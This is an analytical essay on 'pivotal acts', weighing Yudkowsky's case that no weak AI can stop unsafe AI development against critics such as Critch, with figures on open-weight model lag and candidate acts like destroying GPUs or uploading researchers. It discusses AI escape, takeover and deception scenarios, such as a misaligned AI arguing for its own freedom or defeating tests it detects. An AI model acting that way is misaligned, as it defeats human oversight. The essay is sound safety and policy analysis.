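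Whoever controls those institutions or machines may also become reluctant to give up control. Arbital warns that a task AGI tempts its users for as long as they have it, whereas a sovereign tempts its makers mainly while they are building it. A group that has just stopped every competitor would have to give up its advantage, or at least share control of it, for everyone to share in the reflection. Carlsmith finds some ways of stabilising the world through top-down control "quite scary", which is partly why he leaves stabilisation out of his definition. MacAskill also notes the paradox that people may have to lock in some rules to keep anyone from locking in their values.

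The two-stage plan still seems better than settling the long-run future in a hurry. But if the first stage goes badly, the builders may end up making the postponed choice of values themselves, with nobody able to object.

### Does a minimal AI have to save the world?

Some critics reject the minimality principle's starting point. They think a minimal AGI should be one that people can meaningfully align and that is as harmless as possible, and that it would not be required to deal with anybody else's AI. People could use what they learn from such a system to build a stronger one later.

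Critics argue that giving the AI a world-saving task makes the situation worse. The AI might not shut down soon enough and might destroy the world itself. If it did shut down, the people it had acted against would be furious and would start again. The builders would be tempted to switch it back on to keep control, and since nobody had agreed to their rule, they might have to rule as tyrants. Other developers who heard of the plan would have a reason to hurry and to make their own systems better at changing the world by force.

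Yudkowsky would reply that building a harmless system doesn't stop someone else from building a dangerous one. People would at least learn something from the critics' system, but that would help only if they had time to apply it.

The critics are right that a good first AI is one its makers can keep away from pivotal acts, because they can then study it with far less at stake and their rivals have less reason to fear them. But a laboratory that has built one still needs a way to deal with rivals who are six months behind. People could handle this through an agreement or a law, and the AI could then stay as modest as the critics want. Supporters of the minimality principle give the job to the AI because they doubt that people can do it in time. Yudkowsky adds that no AI weak enough to be harmless could do it either.

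## The argument that a weak safe system is not enough

In a 2022 list of arguments, Yudkowsky summarized this claim as "there are no pivotal weak acts". He uses "weak act" to mean something an AI could do while it was still passively safe, meaning too weak to do great harm whatever its goals. Whether pivotal weak acts exist depends partly on what counts as pivotal, and he had chosen a demanding definition years earlier.

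### What counts as pivotal

Arbital defines pivotal acts as "actions that will make a large positive difference a billion years later". Neither curing cancer nor making a billion dollars on the stock market qualifies, because unsafe AI would be just as much of a threat afterwards. A world government that closely monitored dangerous technologies is a borderline case.

Arbital also calls this a guarded definition, meaning that readers should not stretch it. It explains why through an imaginary conversation about a theorem-proving machine. Alice wants to build an AI that only answers questions. Bob worries that it might develop other goals, and that a machine much cleverer than its makers could use its answers to achieve them. So Alice seals the computer in a chamber on the Moon, tells it nothing about humans, and limits its answers to a few bits. Bob still objects, since even a few bits of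 policy advice could steer people towards building a hostile AI. In Alice's final design, people choose a mathematical statement in advance and the AI looks for a proof of it from the standard axioms of set theory. A simple program checks the proof and outputs 1 or 0, and nobody ever sees the proof.

Bob agrees that this might be safe, but he can't see how it would save the world. Alice points out that it could take mathematics further than humans would in two hundred years. Bob replies that alignment researchers rarely know exactly which theorem they need, because most of their work is thinking up the theorems, so the machine might put them ahead by only a week or a month. If Alice let the machine suggest theorems too, it would be far more useful, but it would also have a way to influence the design of later AI systems.

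The guard is meant to exclude arguments like Alice's appeal to mathematics in general. Many people contribute to mathematics, and one more contribution probably won't change whether humanity survives. Arbital gives a similar example of a researcher who wants a safety grant to write about driverless trucks. The trucks might cause unemployment, which might slow economic growth, which might make countries more hostile to one another, which might make an AI arms race harder to prevent. Even if every step were true, the effect could be tiny.

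Arbital contrasts this with an AI that scans the brains of fifty human researchers and runs them as software at 10,000 times normal speed. Each researcher would do about 27 years of work a day. They might still fail to solve alignment, but Arbital counts the act as pivotal because nobody would otherwise have had that much time to work on it. So an act can be pivotal without using force against anyone or solving alignment.

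*“Pivotal Acts” means something specific* criticizes stretching the term to cover anything that delays AGI by a few years or decades. A commenter replies that a six-year delay can be pivotal if somebody also has a plan that will succeed within six years. A delay that people can extend for as long as the work takes would count too.

### Five premises

The part of Yudkowsky's list that concerns weak systems comes down to five premises:

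1. Other developers will be able to build dangerous AI soon after the first one does.
2. Unless somebody stops them, at least one of them will do it unsafely.
3. A safe system that leaves those developers alone leaves the risk in place.
4. Stopping all of them is beyond what people can do today.
5. An AI that can stop them all is dangerous if it is misaligned.

The first three premises imply that somebody has to stop the other developers, the fourth that doing so takes an AI, and the fifth that this AI isn't passively safe. Its makers must therefore align a dangerous system, and a laboratory that knows only how to make weak systems safe will fail. Yudkowsky compares an AI strong enough for the job to the core of a nuclear reactor, which melts down unless its design actively prevents this.

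He bases the first premise on the spread of computer chips and the steady publication of better algorithms. He thinks that if the leading developers all agreed to hold back, they would only postpone the problem, because weaker developers would eventually be able to build AGI too. Only a complete worldwide halt to progress in both hardware and software would remove the deadline.

A later restatement, *An artificially structured argument for expecting AGI ruin*, more carefully recommends using AGI for a pivotal act only if it makes sense to build AGI at all, which leaves open the possibility that nobody should. Some members of Google DeepMind's alignment team went through Yudkowsky's list and disagreed among themselves about many of its points. *DeepMind alignment team opinions on AGI ruin arguments* puts four of the five points used here among the most controversial, including the claims that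 people can't cooperate to avoid AGI and that there are no pivotal weak acts.

### Useful, dangerous and able to prevent

Much of the disagreement is about the order of three levels of capability:

- The usefulness threshold, U, is the capability at which AI speeds up safety work substantially.
- The danger threshold, D, is the capability at which a misaligned system could cause a global catastrophe.
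- The prevention threshold, P, is the capability at which one system could, against opposition, stop all others from building unsafe AI.

"There are no pivotal weak acts" then means roughly that P is not below D. (It is slightly broader, since speeding up the fifty researchers would be pivotal without stopping anybody.) If P were below D, a laboratory could build a system between the two and use it to stop everyone else, without running anything capable of a catastrophe. The claim leaves open where U lies. If U is below D, AI between those two levels can help researchers a great deal without being able to destroy the world, even if P is far out of reach.

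Defenders of the claim argue that a system that could defeat all of a laboratory's rivals could probably defeat the laboratory too, because they have much the same protection. Both have skilled staff, guarded computers and plans that they don't want anyone to disrupt. This is a good reason to think that a preventing AI would be hard to control, but a weaker reason to think that it could cause a global catastrophe. To kill a billion people, an AI that had taken over a laboratory's data centre would still have to do something with the computers, such as using them to make itself more capable.

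*Relevant powerful agent*, an older Arbital page, observed that proposals for safe AI usually restrict the system until it can no longer solve the larger problem, while proposals for AI that could solve it run into all the usual dangers. But it presented finding something in between as an open problem.

*Bounded AI might be viable* describes a possible "Goldilocks Zone" of systems that would deliver much of the benefit of superintelligence, which is a higher bar than U, without reaching the combinations of capabilities that create catastrophic risk. Combinations matter because a system might be excellent at spotting hidden data centres in satellite photographs and know no biology. With several kinds of capability, there is no single P or D to compare, so the question is whether every combination that can prevent unsafe AI can also cause a catastrophe.

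The thresholds also change. Better defences raise D. P rises if the rivals have AI systems nearly as good as the laboratory's, and falls if governments have already shut down most of them.

### How far behind are the others?

Yudkowsky guessed that two years after the leading developer becomes able to destroy the world, five others will be able to as well. Nobody can test that directly, but several groups measure how far open-weight models trail the best closed ones. A model's weights are the numbers it learned in training, and when a company publishes them, anyone with suitable computers can run or modify the model.

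In May 2026 Epoch AI found that the best open-weight models had trailed the closed frontier by an average of four months, or 8 points on its capabilities index, since January. This estimate counts an open model as having caught up with an older closed one unless the closed one is significantly better. If the open model must score higher, the lag is six months. Kimi K2.6, an open model that the Chinese company Moonshot released in April 2026, scored 151.6, between OpenAI's GPT-5 from August 2025 (150.0) and Google's Gemini 3 Pro from November 2025 (153.5).

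The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, found a similar lag in hacking. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from July 2026, puts the lag at four to seven months, compared with six to ten for most of 2025. On short tasks, GLM-5.2, released in June by the Chinese company Z.ai, did about as well as Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 from February. On long simulated attacks, it only matched Opus 4.5 from November 2025. One attack was a 32-step break-in to a corporate network that AISI thought would take a human expert about 20 hours.

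It isn't clear that the gap is still closing. AISI warned that its result couldn't be used to predict how soon open models would match two closed ones, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, which had made unusually large jumps in April. AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), tested Moonshot's next model. Their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) put it significantly below the newest frontier models. By October, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* put the lag in hacking at six to seven months.

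These figures may also understate how far behind the followers are. Developers can tune a model to do well on public tests, and *How far behind are open models?* estimates that the real gap is almost twice what such tests show. Laboratories also don't release some of their best models. Even so, doubling a four-month gap gives only eight months, a third of Yudkowsky's two years.

His figure of five developers may be about right for those who can build a dangerous model, but too low for those who can run one. Once a company publishes a model's weights, everyone with enough hardware can run it, and nobody can recall the copies. In August 2025 Epoch AI found that models small enough for consumer graphics cards matched the frontier within a year. Most people who can run such a model could not have built it. A handful of companies, most of them Chinese, produced the strongest open models in Epoch's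 comparison, and if they stopped publishing weights, nearly everyone else would fall much further behind.

The evidence therefore supports the first premise for ordinary capability, with a shorter delay than Yudkowsky assumed. The premise could still fail where it matters most, because a developer whose AI does most of its research might pull away from the field or keep the crucial discoveries secret. Past lags were measured against companies that sold access to their models and had strong reasons to release them quickly.

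### Will one of them be careless?

Yudkowsky thinks that an AGI built with today's methods would almost certainly kill everyone, so for him the second premise hardly needs an argument. But the premise can be true even if each developer is fairly careful, because small risks add up.

Suppose, purely for illustration, that there are ten developers and that each has a 2% chance per year of causing a global catastrophe, independently of the others. Over ten years that makes 100 separate chances for something to go wrong. The probability that nothing does is 0.98¹⁰⁰, or about 13%. If each developer's yearly risk is 0.1%, the probability is 0.999¹⁰⁰, or about 90%. Other assumptions change the answer a great deal:

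| Developers and yearly risk | How the risks are related | Chance of no catastrophe in ten years |
|---|---|---|
| Ten at 2% | Independent | 13% |
| Ten at 0.1% | Independent | 90% |
| A hundred at 0.1% | Independent | 37% |
| Nine at 0.1% and one at 20% | Independent | 10% |
| Ten, either all at 0.1% or all at 3.9%, with equal probability | Everyone depends on how hard alignment turns out to be | 46% |
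| Ten at 2% | All fail in the same year or none does | 82% |

The third row illustrates a concern about open weights, since a risk that is tolerable with ten developers may not be tolerable with a hundred. In the fourth row, nine careful developers can't make up for one reckless one, and Yudkowsky's argument is usually about this situation.

In the last two rows each developer's average risk is still 2%, but the world is much more likely to survive than in the first row. Developers copy one another's methods, so their systems may well share the same flaws. If they do, many of the 100 chances are the same chance counted again, which weakens the second premise and makes stopping the other developers less valuable. With independent risks, stopping nine of the ten developers raises the chance of survival from 13% to 82%. If all ten developers' systems fail together, the chance of survival is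 82% whether or not anyone stops the nine, and only better alignment raises it.

Competition can raise every developer's risk above 2%, because if one company skips its safety tests to save a month, its rivals may skip theirs too. A frightening accident might instead lower everyone's risk. The model leaves out both effects because it holds each developer's risk constant.

Some evidence suggests that followers take fewer precautions. CAISI found that GLM-5.2 would help develop cyberattacks and refused fewer sensitive biology questions than the American models it was compared with. It resisted attempts to trick it better than other Chinese open models did, but people who run it on their own computers can still get around its safeguards. According to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*, a voluntary White House scheme for reviewing the hacking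 abilities of frontier models reportedly left out open models. This evidence concerns misuse by people and doesn't show whether a much more capable model from the same company would be misaligned. But a company that takes little care to prevent misuse may not take much more care to prevent misalignment.

The third premise is hard to deny as Yudkowsky words it, but a weak system could still affect what the other developers do. If it finds a cheap safety method and they adopt it, each developer's yearly risk might fall from 2% to 0.1% without anyone being stopped.

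### What is it that people cannot do?

The fourth premise is the most ambiguous of the five. People may be unable to stop every dangerous project because they lack the ability, the labour, the evidence or the will, and an AI might need a very different level of capability to supply each one.

Governments lack the ability to stop unsafe AI if nobody knows how to do it. For example, no government knows how to find and disable every large computer that a hostile state has hidden underground. An AI that solved this problem would have to invent things that people can't, and then either use them itself or explain them to somebody who could. Its capability might well be at or above D. Yudkowsky mostly has this case in mind, and his usual example is an AI that destroys all the world's GPUs, the chips used to train AI.

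A shortage of labour is different, because software could fill it without being able to overpower anyone. Suppose 200 data centres have agreed to inspection, and checking the records from each one takes 50,000 hours a year. That is 10 million hours in total, or full-time work for more than 5,000 trained inspectors. If only 300 exist, copies of a program that could read the records as reliably as a junior inspector would make up the difference.

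A common argument for the claim that there are no pivotal weak acts leaves out limits on time and staff. It holds that an AI too weak to be dangerous can't do anything that a committed group of people couldn't do, so if a weak AI could save the world, people could already save it without one. But people could in principle do a great deal that they will never have the time or staff to do. Spreadsheets, for example, changed how companies run, even though a big enough room of clerks could do the same work.

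People may also be able to stop a project but lack the evidence to justify it. They might not know whether a new training method produces systems that deceive their operators, or whether a foreign laboratory is keeping its promises. AI could help by running thousands of experiments or searching for signs of cheating. This may require no more capability than U if people can check the results themselves. If they can't, they need to trust the AI first, and a misaligned one could mislead them into closing the wrong project.

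Finally, people may not want to act. A government needs no AI to close a data centre in its own territory, because it can cut off the electricity. Yudkowsky mocks the idea that a chatbot could create the will to do this by posting well-informed arguments on social media. He thinks such posts would be nice to have but would prevent nothing. An extraordinarily persuasive AI might do better, but it would also be dangerous to its operators. The will to act might also come from something else, such as an accident.

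The argument depends on the first of these readings, because only an AI that supplies the missing ability has to be dangerous. But a lack of ability isn't enough to establish the conclusion. Suppose four people, who can each lift 65 kilograms, are trying to move a 300-kilogram piano. They fail because together they can lift only 260 kilograms. A fifth person who is no stronger brings the total to 325, so the group can now move the piano, even though the fifth person couldn't have moved it alone.

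In the same way, people may need an AI's help to stop unsafe AI even though the AI that helps them is far below P. The fourth premise is about what people can't do without help, while the fifth is about an AI that can do the whole job alone. Linking the two requires the assumption that a single system does everything, against opposition. If people, institutions and several weaker systems can share the job, both premises can be true and the conclusion false.

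Yudkowsky's supporters have two good replies to the idea that people could stop unsafe AI with a weak system that does only the part they can't do themselves. First, that part may be so hard that a weak system couldn't do it, and any system that could would be capable enough to be dangerous. Second, opponents can use weak AI too. If inspectors use AI to find hidden computers, the people hiding them can use AI to hide them better, which may leave both sides roughly where they started. Dividing the work between people and a weak system therefore works best when the other side consents to inspection, or at least can't use the same tools equally well.

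People similarly disagree about whether small measures add up. In the discussion of *“Pivotal Acts” means something specific*, one critic argues that the concept draws an artificial line between pivotal acts and everything else. He says engineers make a nuclear power plant safe with many layers of protection, not one heroic intervention. Rob Bensinger, who defends the concept, replies that AGI is a new kind of event and that general lessons about complex systems may not apply to it. Another defender adds that people can combine many vague, helpful-sounding plans and still be in danger.

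The ten-developer example can show what each side is relying on. If each developer has a yearly risk of 2%, a safety measure that removes a third of that risk raises the chance of no catastrophe in ten years from 13% to 26%. This is a big improvement, but disaster is still the likelier outcome. Ten such measures, each removing a third of whatever risk remains, raise the chance to about 97%, although no one measure would have been enough. But the measures have to work independently. If all ten depend on, say, the AI not realising that it is being tested, an AI that does realise it can defeat them all at once, so the ten together reduce the risk little more than one would.

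So the critics are right that Arbital's definition can lead people to overlook a good plan. Someone who looks only for single actions that transform the world's prospects will reject each of the ten measures as just one contribution among many, and may conclude that nothing weak can work. Nobody has found a pivotal weak act, which is some evidence that none exists, but it isn't evidence that a combination of individually non-pivotal acts would fail.

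The other condition, opposition, varies more than Yudkowsky's argument allows. He notes that the developers who have to be stopped don't want to be, and that they are at roughly the same level as whoever is trying to stop them. That fairly describes one AI company facing another, or the United States facing China, but not a government facing a company on its own soil. How much a single system would have to do by force depends on which opponents remain after people have used the powers they already have.

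## What it would take for one system to stop the others

To stop every other developer against opposition, a system would have to do five jobs:

1. find every project that could produce unsafe AI, including the secret ones
2. reach each project, wherever it is and whoever guards it
3. disable it
4. keep it disabled, and keep new projects from replacing it
5. avoid unacceptable harm along the way

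A system that is good at one of these jobs may be bad at the others, and small chances of failure add up. Suppose there are twenty rival projects, and the system has a 98% chance of succeeding at each of the first three jobs for each project. The chance that all 60 steps succeed is 0.98⁶⁰, or about 30%. A project that the system misses might be too far behind to matter, but the hardest ones to find probably belong to governments with good engineers and plenty of money.

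A misaligned system could cause a global catastrophe without doing most of this work, because it wouldn't have to find everyone, keep anything disabled, or avoid harm. So a system that could prevent unsafe AI by itself could usually cause a catastrophe too.

Four candidate acts come up repeatedly, and their requirements differ greatly. An upload here is a human mind that runs as software.

| Act | Finding and reaching | Disabling | Keeping disabled | Harm to avoid |
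|---|---|---|---|---|
| Destroy all GPUs | Every such chip in the world | Physical destruction | Destroy the replacements too | War, and the loss of everything else that runs on GPUs |
| Sabotage software, then monitor | Every serious project, including those that are offline | Ruin the work and all copies of it | Watch the world's computers indefinitely | War, and the loss of privacy |
| Raise human intelligence | Not needed | Not needed | Not needed | Injury to the people enhanced |
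| Run uploaded researchers at high speed | Not needed for research | Not needed for research | Not needed for research | Mistreatment of the uploads, and leaks of how brains work |

Only the first two acts stop anyone. The other two make it more likely that careful people solve alignment first, but their rivals keep working.

### Destroying the world's GPUs

Yudkowsky's usual example of a pivotal act is "burn all GPUs". In *AGI Ruin*, his 2022 list of arguments, he calls it a mild overestimate of the power needed to keep anyone else from destroying the world. He doesn't advocate it. He thinks every pivotal act anyone knows of is too far outside what people consider acceptable to discuss, so he chose an example he could honestly disown.

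He uses the example mainly to test proposals for making AI safe. He asks how each one would help to align a system that could shut down all the GPUs in the world, and he thinks many clever-sounding proposals fail this test.

Yudkowsky thinks a system built to destroy all GPUs would be needlessly difficult to align, because the machines hunting for GPUs would have to operate everywhere, among people and objects their designers had never thought about. Developers usually improve an AI by letting it fail many times at tasks where failure does little harm, but the system couldn't practise destroying all GPUs because people would notice the first failed attempt. It would have to succeed the first time, after training only on easier and safer tasks.

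It is hard to tell how mild the overestimate is, because it depends on how long the other projects must be stopped. Training the most capable models takes huge numbers of chips in a fairly small number of buildings, so stopping the leading projects for a year would take much less than the example suggests and wouldn't require destroying every consumer graphics card. But if Yudkowsky is right that weaker developers will eventually be able to build AGI too, a lasting stop would eventually have to cover a lot of ordinary hardware, and the example would only slightly exaggerate what that takes.

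### Sabotage followed by monitoring

People who expect AI to improve gradually tend to doubt that the first AGI could do anything so spectacular. They imagine it using more conventional methods, first sabotaging existing AI projects through their software and then running an elaborate monitoring system to catch new ones. This approach requires fewer inventions, but the AGI would still have to reach nearly every project.

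Stuxnet, a computer worm that damaged Iran's uranium centrifuges around 2010, is a useful comparison. Its makers, probably two governments working together, aimed it at one kind of equipment that they knew in detail, but by common estimates it destroyed only about a tenth of the centrifuges. Stopping every AI project in the world is a much broader task. However, Stuxnet is only one case, and the attackers had no AGI to help them.

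AI projects are also easier to restore than centrifuges. Companies keep backups, some of them offline, and have spare computers in storage. A model's weights fit on a few disks. A laboratory that loses its working copy but has a good backup might be set back a week.

A rival that recovers from sabotage will also be alarmed, better guarded and probably angry. If it is a nuclear-armed state, it might treat the sabotage as an act of war. So a system that can do most, but not all, of what is needed to stop its rivals may leave the world in more danger than before.

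Some people think that the first AGI will be too weak to stop the others, but that once many groups have AGI, whoever attacks first will win. These beliefs seem to conflict, because if a first strike can defeat everyone, the first developer could presumably use one to prevent unsafe AI. They are compatible if attacking becomes easier with time, or if a later attacker is willing to do far more damage. The second is quite plausible, since a laboratory that refuses to kill millions of people has fewer options than an attacker that doesn't care.

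More intelligence doesn't remove every delay, either. Engineers point out that designing something often takes much less time than building it, finding out why it doesn't work and building it again. If every redesign means waiting twelve weeks for parts, a six-month lead allows only two rounds. These delays are a bigger problem for plans that need new machines than for sabotage by software. Yudkowsky expects a sufficiently capable AI to become independent of human infrastructure without much difficulty. If he is right, the delays are less of an obstacle, but such a system is also extremely dangerous if it is misaligned.

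### One act becomes permanent enforcement

People will rebuild what the system destroys. Even some defenders of pivotal acts accept that destroying all the GPUs once wouldn't be enough, because chip factories would make more. Destroying the factories as well would delay this longer, but people can rebuild those too.

The value of extra time depends on how much time people already had. The online discussion *Launch a nuclear weapon at every semiconductor fab on earth* considers an extreme hypothetical in which destroying the factories gains about ten years. One participant says that the world would then be different but not obviously better. Another answers that if AI were going to kill everyone in six months to two years, ten years would be five to twenty times as long to solve alignment. If people already had fifty years, the same delay would add only a fifth to their time.

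To make the effect last, somebody has suggested machines that would stay in the world and destroy any GPU they found. A critic replied that people would find ways around the machines' definition of a GPU. The builders would have to keep updating the definition as engineers found new loopholes. Stopping the others would then take ongoing enforcement rather than a single act, and the enforcer would have to understand computing at least as well as the people trying to evade it.

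A laboratory that had destroyed property in every country could also expect governments to try to seize or bomb it. Some critics conclude that the laboratory would have to be able to defeat every army on Earth and then govern, or at least control the governments. That is probably too strong, because a laboratory working for a powerful state would have that state's protection, though it would still have to deal with other states.

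Keeping others from building unsafe AI until alignment is solved is a smaller job than controlling the world forever, and its defenders never claimed that one system should do the larger job. However, nobody knows how long alignment will take, so a system built to stop unsafe AI has to be able to continue indefinitely.

### Smarter or faster researchers

Raising human intelligence avoids these problems because it doesn't involve fighting anyone. Arbital counts it as a pivotal act only if the best enhanced people become qualitatively and significantly smarter than the smartest unenhanced people. A very expensive treatment that adds the equivalent of five IQ points and doesn't work reliably on people who are already very smart would not count. A gene therapy that gave everyone the equivalent of an IQ of at least 120 is a borderline case. It might do more good overall, but alignment may need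 a few people to have ideas that nobody can have today.

Human enhancement is likely to be slow. If it works only on embryos, the first enhanced researchers are about twenty years away, too late to help a laboratory with a six-month lead. An adult treatment would be faster, but doctors would still need time to test it. Enhanced people might also work for a careless developer.

Uploading could save much more time. Arbital's fifty uploaded researchers, running at 10,000 times normal speed, would do 50 × 10,000 = 500,000 researcher-years of work in one calendar year. A thousand ordinary researchers would need 500 years to do as much. Even if building the scanner left only one week of a six-month lead, the uploaded researchers would do about 9,600 researcher-years of work in that week.

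But the researchers would have to wait whenever they needed something from the outside world. A one-day experiment would take 27 years of their time. Let s be the share of the work, measured at ordinary speed, that nobody can speed up. The overall speed-up is 1 / (s + (1 − s)/10,000).

| Share of work that can't be sped up | Overall speed-up | Researcher-years per calendar year |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10,000 times | 500,000 |
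| 0.1% | About 900 times | About 45,000 |
| 1% | About 100 times | About 5,000 |
| 10% | About 10 times | About 500 |

Pure mathematics would be near the top of the table, while much current alignment research would be nearer the bottom because it consists of training and testing AI models. The researchers could think about other things while they waited, so these figures are somewhat pessimistic. Still, if a tenth of the work can't be sped up, fifty uploads would accomplish about as much as an institute with 500 staff. That would be valuable, but it is very far from the "practically-unlimited time" that Arbital imagines them having to check their work.

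Computing power is another difficulty. Running fifty people at 10,000 times normal speed takes about as much of it as running 500,000 people at normal speed. Anyone with that much hardware could probably run very capable AI on it instead, and a rival might do so first. Brain scanning is also dangerous. Arbital lists as a possible existential catastrophe a scenario in which a detailed scan reveals how the brain's algorithms work and somebody quickly uses them to build an AI that doesn't share human values.

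Uploads could also stop rivals themselves. Bensinger suggests running thousands of very fast copies of the best thinkers, who would watch the world's AGI projects and intervene locally before anything dangerous happened. He prefers this to destroying GPUs because the interventions could be precise. But the copies would then have to do all five jobs. As people, they would have the advantage of a human understanding of what to avoid, though no person has ever lived for a thousand years at that speed or had that kind of power over everyone else.

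### Does a limited task need ambitious values?

According to Arbital, most interesting goals can require "arbitrarily complicated value identification problems to pursue safely". If that is right, the minimal aim may need much of the understanding that makes the ambitious one so hard, even though destroying chips seems to require little moral knowledge, since the builders want the chips broken and everything else left alone.

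Suppose the system is about to disable a data centre that is training a dangerous AI and also stores the records of forty hospitals. It could wait until the hospitals have moved their records, but the training might finish first. It could warn the hospitals, but the warning would reach the developers too. It could act at once, but some patients would probably die. The right choice depends on how likely the AI is to be dangerous and how many deaths are worth accepting to avoid a week's delay. Similar questions would come up at thousands of other sites, and no programmer could answer them all in advance.

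One reply is to build an AI that avoids side effects, such as demolishing a town to make room for its equipment. This doesn't help much with the hospitals, because they lose their records as a direct result of what the AI was told to do. A general rule against large effects wouldn't work either, since changing what every developer in the world can do is a very large effect and the rule would forbid it.

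Another reply is to have people approve each step, so that they supply the values and the AI only needs to ask. This may be practical. If there were 100,000 sites and each took ten minutes to review, the job would take about 16,700 hours, or about a month for a hundred reviewers. But the reviewers would rely on the AI's description of each site, and they might approve every step without seeing the combined effect. All hundred would also have to keep the plan secret from the projects it targeted.

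The builders could instead choose an act that involves little contact with society. For uploading, Arbital suggests a behaviorist genie, an AI that would barely model human minds and would have to build the scanner without simulating whole human brains as test cases. Volunteers would then come to one building to be scanned. Nobody would have to explain human values to the AI, because the uploaded researchers would already have them.

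This is the best of the three replies, but it is most convincing for acts that don't stop anyone. A system that has to find and disable every rival must operate where the rivals are, among hospitals, armies and people who don't want it there. The objection therefore applies much more strongly to destroying GPUs than to uploading researchers.

Even when the task is to destroy GPUs, the objection doesn't make the minimal aim as hard as the ambitious one. A surgeon operating on a pianist's hand has to know that the patient wants to keep the use of her fingers, but not whether music is the best use of her life. Similarly, a system that stops unsafe AI needs a great deal of knowledge about what people would hate to lose, but it can leave them to decide what kind of future they want.

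### Harm before anyone acts

A laboratory can do damage just by planning to stop the others. In *"Pivotal Act" Intentions* (2022), the AI researcher Andrew Critch agrees that AGI could cause human extinction, and that some project will probably build an unsafe one if the world allows it. But he doesn't think this means the first group with a safe AGI should use it to attack the others' hardware. He also objects to threats, and to media campaigns in which an AI would produce material meant to get competitors shut down by legal means.

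Critch argues that an organisation built around such a plan would have to hire people who accept, or at least tolerate, a hostile attitude to the rest of the world. These people would find it hard to cooperate with other institutions. As the organisation grew, they would start to suspect colleagues who questioned the plan. If they ever got a powerful system, they would feel pressure to use it quickly, before anyone could stop them or prepare a defence.

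Other companies would eventually hear of the plan, if only because staff change jobs. People there would have reason to fear for their property and even their lives, since an attack on their computers could go wrong and hurt someone. Critch expects these companies to race harder and take more risks. He adds in a follow-up, *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes*, that the head of the laboratory planning this should worry too, because an employee willing to break into other companies for the greater good might decide that it also requires stealing the laboratory's own AI.

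These harms occur whether or not the plan succeeds. If a laboratory has a 5% chance of ever building a system that could stop the others, it still frightens its rivals in the other 95% of cases, when the plan benefits nobody.

Critch thinks humanity should develop the means to disable hardware in emergencies, such as when an AGI has escaped onto the internet, but that AGI developers shouldn't be the ones planning to build them. Before a company has AGI, it will probably have other surprising systems that it can show to influential people outside the industry. Those people could then help bring in regulation, so the company wouldn't have to do everything by force at the last minute.

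A reader's comment on the essay describes this as a trade-off between technical and political ability. One person with unlimited technical ability could ignore politics, and a ruler with unlimited political power would need no special technology. Real plans need some of each, and the more a group has of one, the less it needs of the other.

### Replies to Critch

Critch calls it a fallacy to assume that the laboratory must do everything itself. Many defenders of pivotal acts deny assuming this and say they don't expect governments to act. One commenter objects that "humanity should do X" is not a plan. Others pointed out in 2022 that governments hadn't banned research that makes viruses more dangerous, even though its risks were easier to understand than those of AI and there was far less money to be made from it.

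Another reply is that Critch counts the harms of a laboratory acting alone without comparing its chance of success with that of a joint effort. If acting alone were a hundred times as likely to prevent extinction, considerable fear and mistrust might be worth accepting. Defenders of acting alone sometimes claim a ratio that large but don't derive it from anything. The five jobs give some reason to doubt it, because a government can order companies on its territory to do things that a laboratory would have to bring about by force.

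Critics also doubt that the plan would make the race much worse, since companies already have overwhelming reasons to race. One commenter adds that a laboratory's initial attitude hardly matters, because an aligned AGI would talk its owners into a pivotal act if it was a good idea and out of it if it wasn't. But rivals would react to the laboratory's intentions years before any AGI could give advice. The owners would also have trouble knowing whether to trust the advice, because a misaligned AI seeking more freedom could make a persuasive case by claiming that it needed to stop all the dangerous AIs.

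Bensinger distinguishes two meanings of "safer". A choice can be safer because it is less likely to cause a disaster itself, or because a disaster from any cause is less likely to follow it. Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, American regulators blocked some tests, which reduced the risk of harm from bad tests, but the lack of testing did far more harm. Similarly, he is mildly sceptical that refusing pivotal acts makes the world safer from the laboratories that refuse, and much more sceptical that it makes the world safer overall. He expects careful projects to be slower than careless ones already, so slowing them further unnecessarily could be fatal.

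He doesn't want laboratories to rush, and says that above all they must not destroy the world themselves. He mainly objects that Critch would make the subject shameful to discuss. If a pivotal act turns out to be necessary, he would much rather people had spent decades thinking about it than have a frightened team invent one in its last week.

Bensinger and one of his critics in that discussion have almost opposite expectations. Bensinger thinks that if humanity is saved, there is about a 2–5% chance that a gradual process involving many institutions will have done it. The critic gives roughly the same odds to pivotal acts planned as such. Neither figure was calculated. Both sides agreed that people should be able to talk about unusual solutions.

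Critch makes a good case against founding a laboratory to carry out a pivotal act. He has a weaker answer for a laboratory that never wanted to carry one out but discovers that its new system could stop everyone else. That discovery would be bad news, because it would suggest that rivals were close behind and that regulation had held no one back. The laboratory might then do better with a plan that outsiders had already examined than with a promise never to think about one.

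### Who gives the next order?

A system that can shut down every AI project in the world can probably do many other things that its operators ask. They might begin with one limited order and then give others. They could use the system to stop a war, a government that was mistreating its people, or a newspaper that was printing lies about the operators, and no outside group would be strong enough to prevent it.

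Even a well-meaning group would have to worry that a single member might seize the controls, since the first person to do so might get everything. Critch's argument about hiring adds to this worry, because a laboratory that has selected its staff for their willingness to coerce others would be giving this power to people unusually ready to use it.

Yudkowsky replied that the alternatives also concentrate power. Critch had outlined a worldwide system for shutting down rogue AI, with many states and companies separately installing parts of it. Yudkowsky asked who would run it, how they would monitor every computer and what violence they would use against countries that refused. He also asked whether anyone was sure that the resulting world dictatorship would stay friendly to its citizens. He said he talks about burning all GPUs to be frank that such things are scary, and that a vague plan can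 easily sound less scary.

These are fair questions, and Critch admits that his sketch needs much more detail. But it matters who controls a system, even if the system does the same thing. If five governments each control a necessary part, any one of them can prevent its misuse, whereas if one laboratory controls it all, the public has to trust that laboratory. Any one of the five governments can also block a necessary shutdown, which is why Yudkowsky's supporters doubt that a shared system would act in time.

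Some defenders of a pivotal act compare it to fighting a fire. A fire brigade doesn't hold a vote while the building burns, and it can ask the residents what they want afterwards. That is reasonable if the fire is real and the brigade knows how to put it out. But a fire brigade is accountable to others, and its job ends when the fire is out. A laboratory that had stopped every other developer could overpower anyone who tried to hold it accountable, and it couldn't give up control without letting its rivals rebuild. It could hand the system to a government, but that government and its successors would then have the same power.

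## Whether the needed capability can come without a dangerous agent

The last premise of Yudkowsky's argument is that an AI able to stop every other developer would be dangerous if it were misaligned. This assumes that the AI would have goals of its own. A lock-picking manual contains much of what a burglar needs to know, but it has no goals. If an AI system could be more like the manual than the burglar, people might get the knowledge they need from it without having to worry about what it wanted.

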